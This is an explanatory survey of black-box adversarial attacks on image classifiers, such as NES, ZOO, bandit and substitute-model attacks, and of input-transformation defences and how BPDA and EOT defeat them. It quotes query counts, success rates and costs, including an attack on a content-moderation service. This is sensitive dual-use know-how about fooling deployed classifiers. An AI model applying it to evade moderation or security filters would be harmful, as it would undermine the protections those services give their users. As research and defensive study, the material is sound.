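# Black-box adversarial attacks and stateless input-transformation defences

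## What an attacker can learn from a model's answers

In a black-box adversarial attack, someone who can send inputs to a machine-learning model and read its answers, but cannot look inside it, tries to make it misclassify an input. Most research on these attacks concerns image classifiers, which are programs that assign labels to pictures. Many image classifiers run as paid services on a company's own computers. With Google's Cloud Vision, for example, a customer uploads a picture and gets back a list of labels, ten by default, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. For a sample photograph in Google Cloud's documentation, the labels are "Street" 0.873, "Snapshot" 0.852, "Town" 0.848, "Night" 0.804 and "Alley" 0.713. The customer never sees the model's parameters (the numbers set by training), its architecture, or the full set of labels it can return.

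A list of this kind is enough to mount an attack. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) set out to make Cloud Vision label a photograph of skiers "dog". Its original labels included "skiing" and "ski". They started from a picture of a dog and changed it step by step towards the photograph of the skiers, using the returned scores to keep "dog" on the list. The final image still looked like the skiers, and every pixel value was within 0.1 of the original photograph's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Cloud Vision's top label for it was "Dog", at 91%, and "Snow" was still on the list at 84%.

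### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

The altered photograph is an adversarial example: an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model misclassifies it. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, give the usual formal version. Let f be the classifier, x₀ a clean input that f labels correctly, and ε the limit. Then x is an adversarial example if

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε and f(x) ≠ f(x₀).

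The attack here is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label will do. A targeted attack, like the one on the skiers, must produce a specific wrong label chosen in advance, which is strictly harder. The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. Without it, an attacker could satisfy the definition by replacing the picture of skiers with a picture of a dog.

The double bars stand for a norm, which reduces many small changes to one number. Two norms dominate the literature. The maximum norm (written ℓ∞) is the largest change to any single value in the image. A colour image 299 pixels wide and 299 high, with three colour values per pixel, has 268,203 values. A budget of 0.05 in the maximum norm allows all of them to change at once, each by at most 0.05 up or down, so a value of 0.40 must end between 0.35 and 0.45. On a scale of 0 to 255, 0.05 is about 13 levels.

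The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If every value in the same image changes by the full 0.05, the Euclidean distance is about 25.9, which a Euclidean budget of 5 would rule out. But that budget would let an attacker change 25 values from 0 to 1, which the maximum-norm budget of 0.05 forbids, so a result under one norm can't be simply translated into the other.

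### Kinds of access

An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute the gradient, which gives how fast the model's error grows as each pixel value changes. The attacker can then find an adversarial example by following the gradient towards higher error while staying inside the budget. The operator of a remote service keeps the parameters private, so an attacker on the victim model (the deployed model under attack) must rely on queries. In each query, the attacker sends one input and reads one answer.

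How much an attacker can learn from an answer depends on the service. Some services return a score for every class, and some, like Cloud Vision, only for the top few. An attack that uses these scores is called score-based. Other services return only a label, and an attack that uses only labels is called label-only or, in many papers, "decision-based". In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) regard the label-only case as the most realistic. They give the example of a spam filter, where an email user can see only whether a message was classified as spam.

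Some attackers cannot query the model at all. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) calls them "non-interactive". *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, gives the example of malware that has to get past the filter on someone else's machine without being tested there first. Such an attacker has to rely on a transfer attack, which means training or downloading a model for the same task (a surrogate), using white-box access to it to make an adversarial example, and sending that example to the victim model. The example often works on the victim as well, even when the two models were trained on different data. At the other extreme, *SoK* describes an encrypted model on the attacker's own hardware, which the attacker can query without limit although its parameters stay hidden.

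Ilyas and colleagues measured how these differences affect attacks on Inception V3, a neural network trained on the large ImageNet collection of photographs. They limited perturbations to 0.05 in the maximum norm and chose target labels at random. With all scores visible, they succeeded on 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries. When they could see only the top label and its score, they succeeded on 93.6%, with a median of 49,624. With the top label alone, they succeeded on 90%, though they tested 100 images instead of 1,000, and the median rose to 2.7 million. Clarifai, a company that sold image classification, then charged about $2.40 per thousand queries beyond the first 2,500. At that rate, the three medians come to roughly $28, $119 and $6,500 per image. Hiding the scores raised the price by a factor of more than 200 but did not prevent the attack, and later label-only attacks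 need far fewer queries.

Published attacks don't always get stronger as the attacker sees more of a model's output. Suya and colleagues studied services that return scores for only the top few classes. They adapted attacks from the all-scores setting and beat every earlier result for this kind of access. Their attacks still did worse than the best label-only attacks, even though an attacker who sees a few scores could ignore them and run a label-only attack. Researchers had worked harder on the label-only setting. A low published success rate may therefore reflect a lack of research and be weak evidence that a kind of access is safe.

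### The margin

A score-based attack needs a number that falls as the image gets closer to being misclassified. The usual choice is the margin, the score of the original class minus the score of its strongest rival. If f_y(x) is the score of class y for input x, the margin is

L(x, y) = f_y(x) − max f_t(x), with the maximum taken over all classes t other than y.

The model gives the original label as long as the margin is positive. Once the margin turns negative, another class has a higher score and the attack has succeeded. The following example uses invented scores from a three-class classifier for a photograph of a cat.

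| Image sent | Cat | Fox | Dog | Margin of "cat" | Attacker's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | starting point |
| First change | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.24 | keep |
| Second change | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.28 | discard |
| Many queries later | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.43 | −0.02 | success |

The second change shows why attackers watch the margin and not just the top score. The score for "cat" fell to 0.56, its lowest value so far. But the share it lost went to "dog", and the score for "fox" fell too, so the lead of "cat" over its nearest rival grew from 0.24 to 0.28. The attacker drops that change, goes back to the previous image and tries another. Fu and colleagues write the whole attack as a loop in which the attacker proposes a change within the perturbation budget, queries the model, and keeps the change if the margin fell. The loop stops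 when the margin is negative or the queries run out. Some attacks follow this loop almost exactly, proposing changes at random. Others compare the scores of many nearby images to estimate the hidden gradient and then step along it.

A label-only attacker sending the same four images would see "cat", "cat", "cat", "dog". The attacker couldn't tell from the first three answers whether the changes were helping, which largely explains the 2.7 million queries.

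### What a defender can change

Suppose a photo archive files every picture under "Night" if the score for that label exceeds 0.8. The archive needs accurate scores that are also stable, so that the same picture is not filed differently tomorrow. An attacker needs the same accuracy and stability, because a fall in the margin from 0.30 to 0.24 is useful only if it comes from the change to the image and not from noise in the service. Any defence that makes the scores less useful to the attacker will therefore make them less useful to the archive to some degree.

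*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) expresses this dilemma as two constraints. The defence may alter the probabilities that the service returns, but it must preserve the top label and keep the changes, summed over all classes, below a fixed limit. A looser limit gives the defence more room to mislead an attacker but makes the scores less meaningful to honest users.

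Other defences, called input transformations or preprocessing, change every input before the model classifies it, for instance by compressing the picture or adding a little noise. An attacker who sends x then gets the margin of the transformed picture instead of the margin of x. The transformation also applies to ordinary users' pictures, and Fu and colleagues point out that it can change the label of a picture that is not an attack.

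Adversarial training changes the model itself. The defender generates adversarial examples and trains the model to label them correctly, so that small changes push the margin below zero less easily. It is one of the few defences that don't distort the model's answers. According to Fu and colleagues, it requires a great deal of computation, loses some accuracy on ordinary inputs, and often protects poorly against kinds of attack missing from the training.

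Input transformations and adversarial training are both stateless defences: they treat each query alone and store nothing about earlier ones. Chen and colleagues argued in 2019 that a remote service need not be stateless. Query attacks send long runs of nearly identical pictures, which ordinary customers seldom do. A stateful defence stores past queries, looks for such patterns and can cancel the account behind them, so Chen and colleagues measure the difficulty of an attack by how many accounts the attacker loses. They concede that their method cannot detect transfer attacks, which do not send these runs of queries. Stateless defences can also do more than clean up inputs. *Counter-Samples* (Bokobza and Mirsky, 2024) describes one that targets the attacker's search by classifying a version of each query that the service has first optimised against the attacker's objective.

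### Measuring success

Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 test images correctly and an attack, within its budgets, turns 60 of those 80 into errors. The attack success rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%. The attack failure rate is the share of correctly classified images whose label survives, here 25%. Accuracy under attack is the share of all 100 images that the model still gets right, here 20%. The three figures describe the same outcome, but confusing them can seriously mislead a reader. An accuracy of 20% sounds worse for the defender than a failure rate of 25%, but it is lower only because it also counts the 20 images that the model got wrong without any attack.

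These percentages mean little without the perturbation budget and the query budget, which is the largest number of queries the attacker may send per input. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku and colleagues, 2019) lists the number of queries and the size of the perturbation as the standard measures of an attack. Even these measures can be confusing, as three results on Cloud Vision show. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports a 70% success rate after 5,000 queries. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) reports 84% with an average of 314 queries, and *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports 91% with an average of 2.9.

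Only part of the apparent improvement in these figures, more than a thousandfold in three years, is real. The two earlier papers tried to remove all of the top three labels from the answer, on 50 images each, whereas the 2022 paper needed only to change the first label, on 100 images. The 5,000 is a cap, while the 314 is an average over only the images on which the attack succeeded. The attacker in the 2022 paper also did most of the work locally, on 20 surrogate models, before sending anything to Google. Surrogate models matter a good deal. When Suya and colleagues gave them to an older attack that had looked weak in a published comparison, the ranking in that comparison no longer held.

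An attacker's knowledge of the defence can affect measured accuracy as much as any budget. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a defence from 2022, distorts the returned scores so that the margin often seems to rise when it is falling. Fu and colleagues tested the version of AAA that its designers thought safe against informed attackers, and measured 61.7% accuracy under an ordinary score-based attack on ImageNet images. Accuracy fell to 41.5% under an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. This attack looks for a falling margin until progress stalls, then looks for a rising one, and keeps alternating. Fu and colleagues were proposing a rival defence, so they had a reason to look for the flaw, but exploiting it required only the scores that the service already returned.

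## 2016–2018: estimating a hidden gradient from returned scores

The attacks of these years all needed a gradient for a model whose parameters the attacker could not see. Attackers either trained a copy of the victim model and computed the copy's gradient, or estimated the victim's own gradient from small differences between its scores. Later attacks have beaten most of the success rates and query counts below, but many later defences target these methods.

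### Attacking a copy of the victim

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) assumed an attacker who sees only the model's output labels and has no large training set. Their attack on a handwritten-digit classifier works as follows.

1. Collect a small starting set, for instance ten pictures of each digit.
2. Send every picture in the set to the victim and record its label.
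3. Train a substitute model on those pictures and labels.
4. From each picture make a new one, by moving every pixel value a fixed step (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1) in the direction that raises the substitute's score for the victim's label. Add the new pictures to the set and go back to step 2.

The attacker makes each new picture by shifting an existing one in the direction that changes the substitute's output fastest, where the victim's labels are most useful. Papernot and colleagues also tried adding random noise to make the new pictures, but training substitutes on them did not work. Each round doubles the set, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds, and labelling them takes 6,400 queries. The attacker then uses the substitute's gradient in a one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel value of a new picture up or down by the full perturbation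 budget, whichever increases the substitute's error.

Papernot and colleagues first attacked a network hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained classifiers on data its customers uploaded. They uploaded 50,000 digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images, and got back a classifier with 94.97% accuracy that they could query but not inspect. Their substitute model classified only 81.20% of test digits correctly, but MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they made with it. When they started from 100 digits drawn by hand on a laptop trackpad, the substitute's accuracy fell to 67.00%, but MetaMind's network still misclassified 78.72% of the examples. With simpler substitutes and 800 queries each, they caused error rates of 96.19% on a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), which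 reports the same two figures, found that adversarial examples also transfer between different kinds of model, so an attacker does not need to know whether the target is a neural network or, say, a decision tree.

These results were less alarming than the company names make them sound. Papernot and colleagues had supplied the training data for all three models, and the task was reading digits. They allowed perturbations of up to 0.3 in the maximum norm, six times the 0.05 that later became common for photographs. The percentages also include images that the models misclassified without any attack, but this changes little because Amazon's model had 92.17% accuracy on clean digits.

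A more serious weakness is that the attacker cannot control whether an example transfers. On a traffic-sign classifier, with the same budget of 0.3, Papernot and colleagues' examples fooled the substitutes at least 98.98% of the time but the victim only 64% to 69%. Targeted examples transfer even less well. Ilyas and colleagues cite a 2017 attack on Clarifai in which 18% of targeted examples made on a group of surrogate models worked. Adversarial training could also stop the substitute attack almost completely. When Papernot and colleagues trained the victim on adversarial examples with changes of 0.3, its error rate under a substitute attack of the same size was 1.31%.

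In one case, though, attacks worked better with the substitute's gradient than with the victim's own. Papernot and colleagues trained another victim on adversarial examples with smaller changes, of 0.15, and attacked it with changes of 0.3. The attacks succeeded 10.12% of the time with the victim's gradient and 38.54% with the substitute's. Training had flattened the victim's gradient close to ordinary pictures but left adversarial examples a little further away, an effect they called gradient masking. The substitute had no such flat region, so its gradient still pointed towards those examples.

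### Measuring the gradient one value at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, avoided the problem of transfer by working on the victim directly. The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which means minimising a function using only its values and not its derivatives. The attacker reads the score of every class and searches for a picture x that minimises

‖x − x₀‖² + c · max(0, log f_y(x) − max log f_t(x)).

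The first term keeps x close to the original picture x₀ in the Euclidean norm, and the constant c sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. The second term is the margin with each score replaced by its logarithm. Chen and colleagues found the logarithm essential because a well-trained network often gives nearly all its probability to one class. For one of their test photographs, of a bagel, the victim gave "bagel" 97.0% and the second-ranked class, "guillotine", 1.15%. Logarithms bring such scores closer together without changing their order.

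To minimise this function the attacker needs its gradient, which has one entry for each value in the picture. Write F for the function and eᵢ for a picture that is 1 at value i and 0 everywhere else. Then entry i is approximately

[F(x + h eᵢ) − F(x − h eᵢ)] / 2h,

where h is a small step, 0.0001 in ZOO. In words, the attacker raises one value slightly, lowers it slightly, and divides the difference between the two results by the distance between them. Only the scores require queries, two for each value. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 150,528 values, so one estimate of the full gradient takes 301,056 queries. At Clarifai's price, that is about $720 for a single step, and an attack may need hundreds of steps.

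In each round of ZOO, the attacker picks 128 pixel values, estimates only their entries in the gradient, using 256 queries, and updates them. For large pictures, the attacker designs the perturbation as a 32-by-32-pixel image and enlarges it to fit, which leaves 3,072 values to adjust. Chen and colleagues fooled the Inception V3 network on 88.9% of 150 ImageNet photographs with untargeted attacks, allowing up to 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries, per photograph. The average Euclidean change was 1.20, against 0.37 for a strong white-box attack.

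The attack had failed on some photographs, including one of a bagel. Chen and colleagues then tried the harder task of making the network label the bagel "grand piano", a class with an initial probability of 0.0006%. They enlarged the perturbation image in stages, from 32 to 64 to 128 pixels a side, and queried the most promising regions more often. The attack first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. It failed when they left out the staged enlargement.

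On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, ZOO succeeded on 96.8% of targeted attacks, while the better of two substitute-model attacks succeeded on 11.48%. Chen and colleagues ran the substitute method themselves, from existing code, so they may not have got its best results. But the gap is too wide for tuning alone to explain, and it is consistent with the poor transfer of targeted examples found elsewhere.

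### Random directions

An attacker can also change all the values at once. Draw a random picture u, with each value taken independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Query the victim at x + σu and at x − σu, where σ is small. If f is now the margin and g its true gradient, then

[f(x + σu) − f(x − σu)] / 2σ ≈ g·u,

where g·u is the sum of the products of matching values in g and u. Two queries therefore give one number, the steepness of the margin along u. Multiplying u by this number gives the picture (g·u)u, which points along u if the margin rises that way and against u if it falls.

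A single picture of this kind is a very bad estimate of g, but the average of many is right. Value i of (g·u)u is the sum over all j of gⱼuⱼuᵢ. Over many draws, uⱼuᵢ averages 0 when j and i differ, because the values are independent, and 1 when they are the same. Only gᵢ remains. The attacker draws m directions and uses

ĝ = (1/m) Σ ( [f(x + σuₖ) − f(x − σuₖ)] / 2σ ) uₖ,

with the sum running over k from 1 to m. This costs 2m queries however large the picture is.

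Ilyas and colleagues took the estimator from natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of methods for optimising functions without derivatives. NES replaces f(x) with its average over random points around x. The gradient of that average is the expected value of f(x + σu)u, divided by σ, and the formula for ĝ estimates it from mirrored pairs of points. An attacker using NES therefore follows the gradient of a slightly smoothed margin. The estimator has stayed in use longer than the attack, and in 2026 Javeri and colleagues still give it as the widely used form, in a one-sided version that compares each f(x + σu) with f(x) and so needs about half the queries. Both versions divide a small difference by a small σ, which magnifies any noise in the scores, and several later defences exploit this.

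The cosine of the angle between ĝ and g measures how good the estimate is: 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Let d be the number of values in the picture, and scale g to length 1. Since ĝ averages to g, the product ĝ·g averages 1. The squared length of ĝ is 1/m² times the sum of (g·uₖ)(g·uₗ)(uₖ·uₗ) over all pairs k and l. The m terms with k = l average d + 2 each, and the m(m − 1) terms with k ≠ l average 1 each. So the average squared length is

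[m(d + 2) + m(m − 1)] / m² = (m + d + 1)/m.

Dividing ĝ·g by the length of ĝ gives a cosine of roughly √(m/(m + d)). For a 224 by 224 colour image and 100 directions, this is √(100/150,628), or about 0.026, so the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about 88.5 degrees.

This poor estimate is useful because it takes so few queries. To a first approximation, a short step against ĝ lowers the margin by 0.026 times as much as an equally long step against the true gradient, so the attacker needs about 39 estimated steps to match one exact step. At 200 queries each, those steps take about 7,800 queries, while obtaining the exact gradient takes 301,056.

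This saving requires the attacker to change the picture more. Nearly all of each step goes sideways, in directions that to a first approximation don't change the margin. These sideways parts point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, so after 39 steps they add up to only about six step lengths, while the small useful parts all point the same way. A maximum-norm budget allows for the extra change. On Inception V3, the white-box attack in Chen and colleagues' comparison needed an average Euclidean change of 0.37, whereas a maximum-norm budget of 0.05 on the same network allows up to 25.9, about 70 times as much. The argument assumes small steps, because the margin's gradient changes as the picture does.

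In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tested how much of the gradient an attacker needs. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they worked out whether each pixel value should go up or down to fool the network. They kept a random 20% of these directions and chose the rest by coin flip. One step of 0.05 in the resulting directions fooled the network on more than 60% of the photographs. These partly random directions are still a far better estimate than fully random ones usually are, because their cosine with the full set of correct directions is 0.2.

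The NES attack itself gives more direct evidence. It succeeded in 99.2% of targeted attacks against Inception V3, using gradient estimates made from 50 queries each, or 25 mirrored pairs. By the formula above, each estimate had a cosine of about 0.01 with the true gradient. The median attack used 11,550 queries, enough for about 230 such estimates.

### Using what the attacker already knows

*Prior Convictions* also proves that NES is hard to improve on if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance and makes few queries compared with the number of values in the picture. The NES estimate is then very close to the least-squares estimate, which is optimal under those conditions. But an attacker does know that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to affect the score in similar ways, and that the gradient changes little from one small step to the next.

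In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by grouping an image's values. The simplest version divides the values into random groups, raises and lowers each group as a block, and gives every value in the group the same estimated gradient. With groups of 100, an image of 3,072 values needs 62 queries per estimate instead of 6,144. A second version moves the image along the principal components of a set of similar images, which are the patterns that account for most of the variation in the set. This version requires the attacker to have such a set.

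Bhagoji and colleagues reached success rates near 100% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with about 8,000 queries per image. They estimated that ZOO needs about 1.5 million queries per image on MNIST and 510,000 on CIFAR-10. ZOO needs more partly because it searches for the smallest change that works, repeating the search up to nine times with different values of c, whereas Bhagoji and colleagues accept any successful change within a fixed size limit.

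They also attacked two content moderation models sold by Clarifai, one of which flags pictures as "not safe for work". On the pictures they chose, the attack succeeded 95.2% of the time, using around 200 queries and about a minute per picture. At Clarifai's listed price, 200 queries cost roughly 50 cents. A moderation model is an easier target than a network with a thousand classes because it has only a few.

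Their attacks also succeeded more than 70% of the time against some adversarially trained networks, whether the adversarial examples used in training came from the network itself or from other models. Papernot and colleagues' failure against an adversarially trained victim was therefore poor evidence about attackers who can query the victim's scores, although the two papers tested different networks.

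Ilyas and colleagues used both kinds of prior knowledge in an attack based on bandit optimisation, a method for making repeated choices when each choice reveals only its own result. To gauge the possible gain, they first compared the gradients at successive steps of an NES attack and found a cosine similarity of about 0.9. NES does not use this similarity because it starts each estimate from scratch.

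The bandit attack keeps a running guess v of the gradient. In each round, the attacker draws a random direction u and makes two queries, one with the picture moved slightly along v + δu and one along v − δu, where δ is small. If the first raises the victim's error more, the attacker shifts v towards u, and otherwise away from it. The attacker then moves the picture a step along v. The bandit attack needs two queries before each step, compared with 50 for NES.

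Because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, the attack gives v one value per colour channel for each square tile. Tiles of 4 by 4 pixels would reduce a 224 by 224 colour image from 150,528 values to 9,408. With 100 random directions, the expected cosine would rise from 0.026 to about 0.10, minus the loss from ignoring differences within each tile.

The comparison below covers untargeted attacks on Inception V3, with 10,000 photographs and at most 10,000 queries for each.

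| Norm | Attack | Mean queries when successful | Attack failure rate | Mean queries on photographs where NES succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 1,735 |
| Maximum | Bandit, earlier gradients | 1,781 | 11.6% | 1,214 |
| Maximum | Bandit, earlier gradients and tiles | 1,117 | 4.6% | 703 |
| Euclidean | NES | 2,938 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| Euclidean | Bandit, earlier gradients | 2,690 | 30.4% | 2,421 |
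| Euclidean | Bandit, earlier gradients and tiles | 1,858 | 15.5% | 999 |

In the second row the bandit attack appears slightly slower than NES. It isn't. It also succeeds on difficult photographs where NES gives up, and these raise its average. On the photographs that NES could handle, it used 30% fewer queries. With tiles as well, it used 2.5 times fewer in the maximum norm and 2.9 times fewer in the Euclidean norm. (The paper's text claims a factor of 5 for the Euclidean norm, which its own table does not support.)

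Later attacks dropped gradient estimation altogether and proposed changes by random search, often with fewer queries still.

### Partial scores on Google Cloud Vision

All the score-based attacks so far assume that the service returns a score for the class the attacker cares about. Google Cloud Vision returned scores only for the labels it listed for an image. When Ilyas and colleagues attacked a photograph of skiers, their target class, "dog", was not listed, so they had no score from which to estimate a gradient.

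The attack starts from a photograph of a dog so that "dog" is already on the list. It then alternates between two moves. The first reduces the limit on how far any pixel value can be from the image of the skiers and forces every pixel to within that limit. This makes the picture look more like the skiers and usually lowers the score for "dog". The second uses NES to raise that score again. If a step would push "dog" off the list, the attacker tries a smaller step. If even the smallest step fails, the attacker increases the limit a little and reduces it more slowly from then on. In the same attack on Inception V3, the limit started at 0.5 and fell by 0.001 at a time until it reached the budget of 0.05.

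Two years earlier, Papernot and colleagues had attacked a digit classifier that they had trained through Google's Prediction API on data they supplied. Cloud Vision was a finished product with several thousand labels, which Google had trained on its own data. Ilyas and colleagues describe theirs as the first targeted attack on it. They showed one image and gave no query count, so their work does not establish how often such an attack succeeds or how many queries it needs.

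## 2016–2020: input transformations and why they failed

An adversarial example depends on many small changes that an attacker has tuned to one exact picture. From 2016, several groups of researchers hoped that slightly altering each incoming picture before classifying it would spoil this tuning without changing what the picture shows. Such a defence can be added to almost any classifier.

Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) showed in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* that adversarial examples made for one image size can lose most of their effect at another. They used DeepLab v2, a network that labels every pixel of a photograph and can process it at full, three-quarter or half size. They made adversarial examples for the full-size version, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. On these images, the network kept only 15.5% of its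 usual labelling score at full size, but 96.9% at half size.

### Ways to clean a picture

JPEG compression was an early candidate defence. It describes each small block of a picture as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, then rounds the amount of each pattern, the fine ones most roughly. This rounding can remove a faint, fine-grained perturbation. In 2016, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy suggested that compression moves an adversarial example back towards the natural images. Arnab and colleagues found that blurring the picture, shifting its colours at random or turning it grey also weakened attacks that did not take the change into account. This suggests a simpler explanation, that JPEG is just one of many alterations to which networks are sensitive.

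Bit-depth reduction rounds every colour value to one of a few levels. It is a form of feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi proposed in 2017 for detecting adversarial examples. Another form smooths the picture by averaging neighbouring pixels.

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, compared JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction with three more elaborate methods. One cuts 30 random squares from the picture, enlarges each to full size and averages the classifier's predictions. Another, total variation minimisation, throws away about half of the pixel values at random and builds the smoothest picture that roughly agrees with the rest. If x is the picture received and M is 1 for each value kept and 0 for each value dropped, the defence looks for the picture z that minimises

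‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖ + λ · TV(z).

⊙ means value-by-value multiplication, so the first term counts disagreement only where the defence kept the original. The total variation TV(z) adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and neighbouring columns, and λ (0.03 in the experiments) sets how much smoothness matters.

Their last method, image quilting, discards all of the attacker's pixels. The defender collects a million patches of 5 by 5 pixels from clean photographs. For each part of an incoming picture, the defence finds the most similar patches in the collection and picks one of them. It then stitches the chosen patches together. The attacker can influence only which patches are chosen.

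In 2018, Xie and colleagues published a randomised defence that needs less computation. It enlarges a picture of 299 by 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330 by 330, then places it at a random position on a black square of 331 by 331. Each picture has 12,528 possible combinations of size and position.

### What Guo's attackers did not know

Guo and colleagues tested their defences on ImageNet against four gradient-based attack methods and reported that the best one eliminated 60% of strong grey-box attacks and 90% of strong black-box attacks. Their definitions of "grey-box" and "black-box" differ slightly from what a reader might expect.

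The researchers' grey-box attacker had the classifier's architecture and parameters but did not know that the defender would transform the image. Their black-box attacker was also unaware of the defence and used a transfer attack, without sending any queries. To test this, the researchers made adversarial examples on an ordinary ResNet-50 (a standard image classifier), transformed them, and gave them to a different network that they had trained on transformed images.

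The transformations gave less protection when the attacker had tuned the adversarial examples to the network being defended. When Guo and colleagues applied them to the inputs of the ordinary ResNet-50, which classifies 76% of clean pictures correctly, the network labelled 40–60% of adversarial examples correctly with averaged crops and 30–40% with total variation minimisation or quilting. Retraining the network on quilted pictures raised the share of defeated attacks to 80–90%, but it also meant that the attacker had tuned the examples to the wrong network. When the attacker had the retrained network's parameters but still did not know about the transformation, JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction became weak defences, and with the other three methods the network classified at most about half of the adversarial examples correctly.

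Guo and colleagues criticised other defences for violating Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key. Yet the attackers they tested against did not know the main component of their own defence. They still expected the defence to withstand attackers who did. Total variation minimisation and quilting are hard to differentiate, so an attacker could not easily compute a gradient through them. Both are also random, so an attacker would have to find a perturbation that survives many versions of the picture. Guo and colleagues left attacks designed around the transformations to future work, and other researchers developed such attacks within months.

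### A smooth stand-in for a rough transformation

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gave attackers a way past each obstacle. For transformations without a usable gradient, it introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a white-box method that assumes the attacker knows the defence.

A defence can round every pixel value to one of eight levels (0, 0.143, 0.286, 0.429 and so on up to 1) using g(x) = round(7x)/7. Values of 0.40 and 0.41 both become 0.429. A small change to the input usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the slope of g is zero almost everywhere. A network's gradient is a product of the slopes of its successive steps, so a zero slope at the rounding step makes the whole gradient zero. An attacker who differentiates the whole system therefore learns nothing, even though the classifier behind the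 rounding is as vulnerable as before.

With BPDA the attacker runs the real rounding forwards, to see what the classifier receives, but pretends on the way back that the rounding did nothing and had a slope of 1. If f is the classifier's margin and x̂ the current picture, the approximation is

∇f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇f(x) at g(x̂).

The attacker rounds the picture, computes the classifier's gradient at the rounded picture, and uses that gradient to change the unrounded one. Suppose the gradient shows that lowering the value of 0.40 would reduce the margin. The attacker lowers it by 0.01 at a time. The first four steps don't change the classifier's input, because 0.39, 0.38, 0.37 and 0.36 all still round to 0.429. The fifth step reaches 0.35, which rounds to 0.286, so a change of 0.05 in the picture has changed the classifier's input by 0.143.

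Not every value can make this jump. A value of 0.43 would have to fall by more than 0.07, which exceeds the budget of 0.05. But if the values are evenly spread, about 35% of them lie within 0.05 of the nearest threshold in the direction the attacker wants. Each of these can change by 0.143 after rounding, so the average change across all values is still about 0.05. Rounding therefore concentrates the attacker's perturbation in fewer values without reducing its average size.

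The same substitution works for other transformations whose output resembles their input, including JPEG compression. When the output looks nothing like the input, the attacker needs a different stand-in. Thermometer encoding, another 2018 defence, turns each pixel value into a string of ones followed by zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced the sudden switch from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp. Gradients computed with a stand-in are slightly wrong, so the attack often takes more steps. They found that using the stand-in in the forward pass as well as the backward pass, though simpler, made the attack much weaker against some defences and useless against others.

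### Averaging over random draws

A random transformation causes a different problem because the gradient changes from run to run. Random resizing and padding, for example, puts the same pixel in a different place each time. An attacker who follows the gradient from one run gets a perturbation tuned to a version of the image that the classifier will probably never receive again.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) looks for a perturbation that works on average. Let T be the set of possible transformations, with their probabilities, and t one random draw from it. Then

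∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x)),

where E is the average over T and the sum runs over n fresh draws t₁ to tₙ. The attacker applies n random transformations to the current picture, computes a gradient for each, averages them and takes a step. Parts of the gradient that depend on one particular draw tend to cancel, while parts that most draws share remain. The attacker must know which transformations the defence can choose, but not which one it will choose next. If the transformation is random and also hard to differentiate, as with quilting, the attacker uses BPDA inside each draw.

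Xie and colleagues had tried something similar against their own resizing and padding. Their strongest attack used a small, fixed set of patterns, and 32.8% of the pictures that had originally been classified correctly still were. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. But EOT does not need to try all 12,528 patterns, because drawing new ones at each step is enough to keep the perturbation from fitting only a few. With changes of at most 0.031 per value, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 0%. They counted an example as successful only if the defended classifier got it wrong ten times out of ten.

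At about the same time, Arnab and colleagues combined averaging with the identity stand-in to attack DeepLab v2. When they averaged gradients over ten draws, random JPEG compression and blurring gave only marginal protection, and random colour shifts and greyscale gave none. Changing the picture size also gave little protection. An attack designed for all three sizes together cut the network's score to between 16.8% and 20.4% of its usual value at every size, including half size, where the full-size attack had hardly worked.

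They did find some value in keeping the transformation secret. Perturbations made to survive JPEG compression or blurring worked poorly when the defender used greyscale or colour shifts instead. Secrecy may therefore help against an attacker who can neither query the system nor learn which transformation it uses. Athalye and colleagues similarly concede that quilting may be stronger if the attacker lacks full information about the process.

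### Nine defences from one conference

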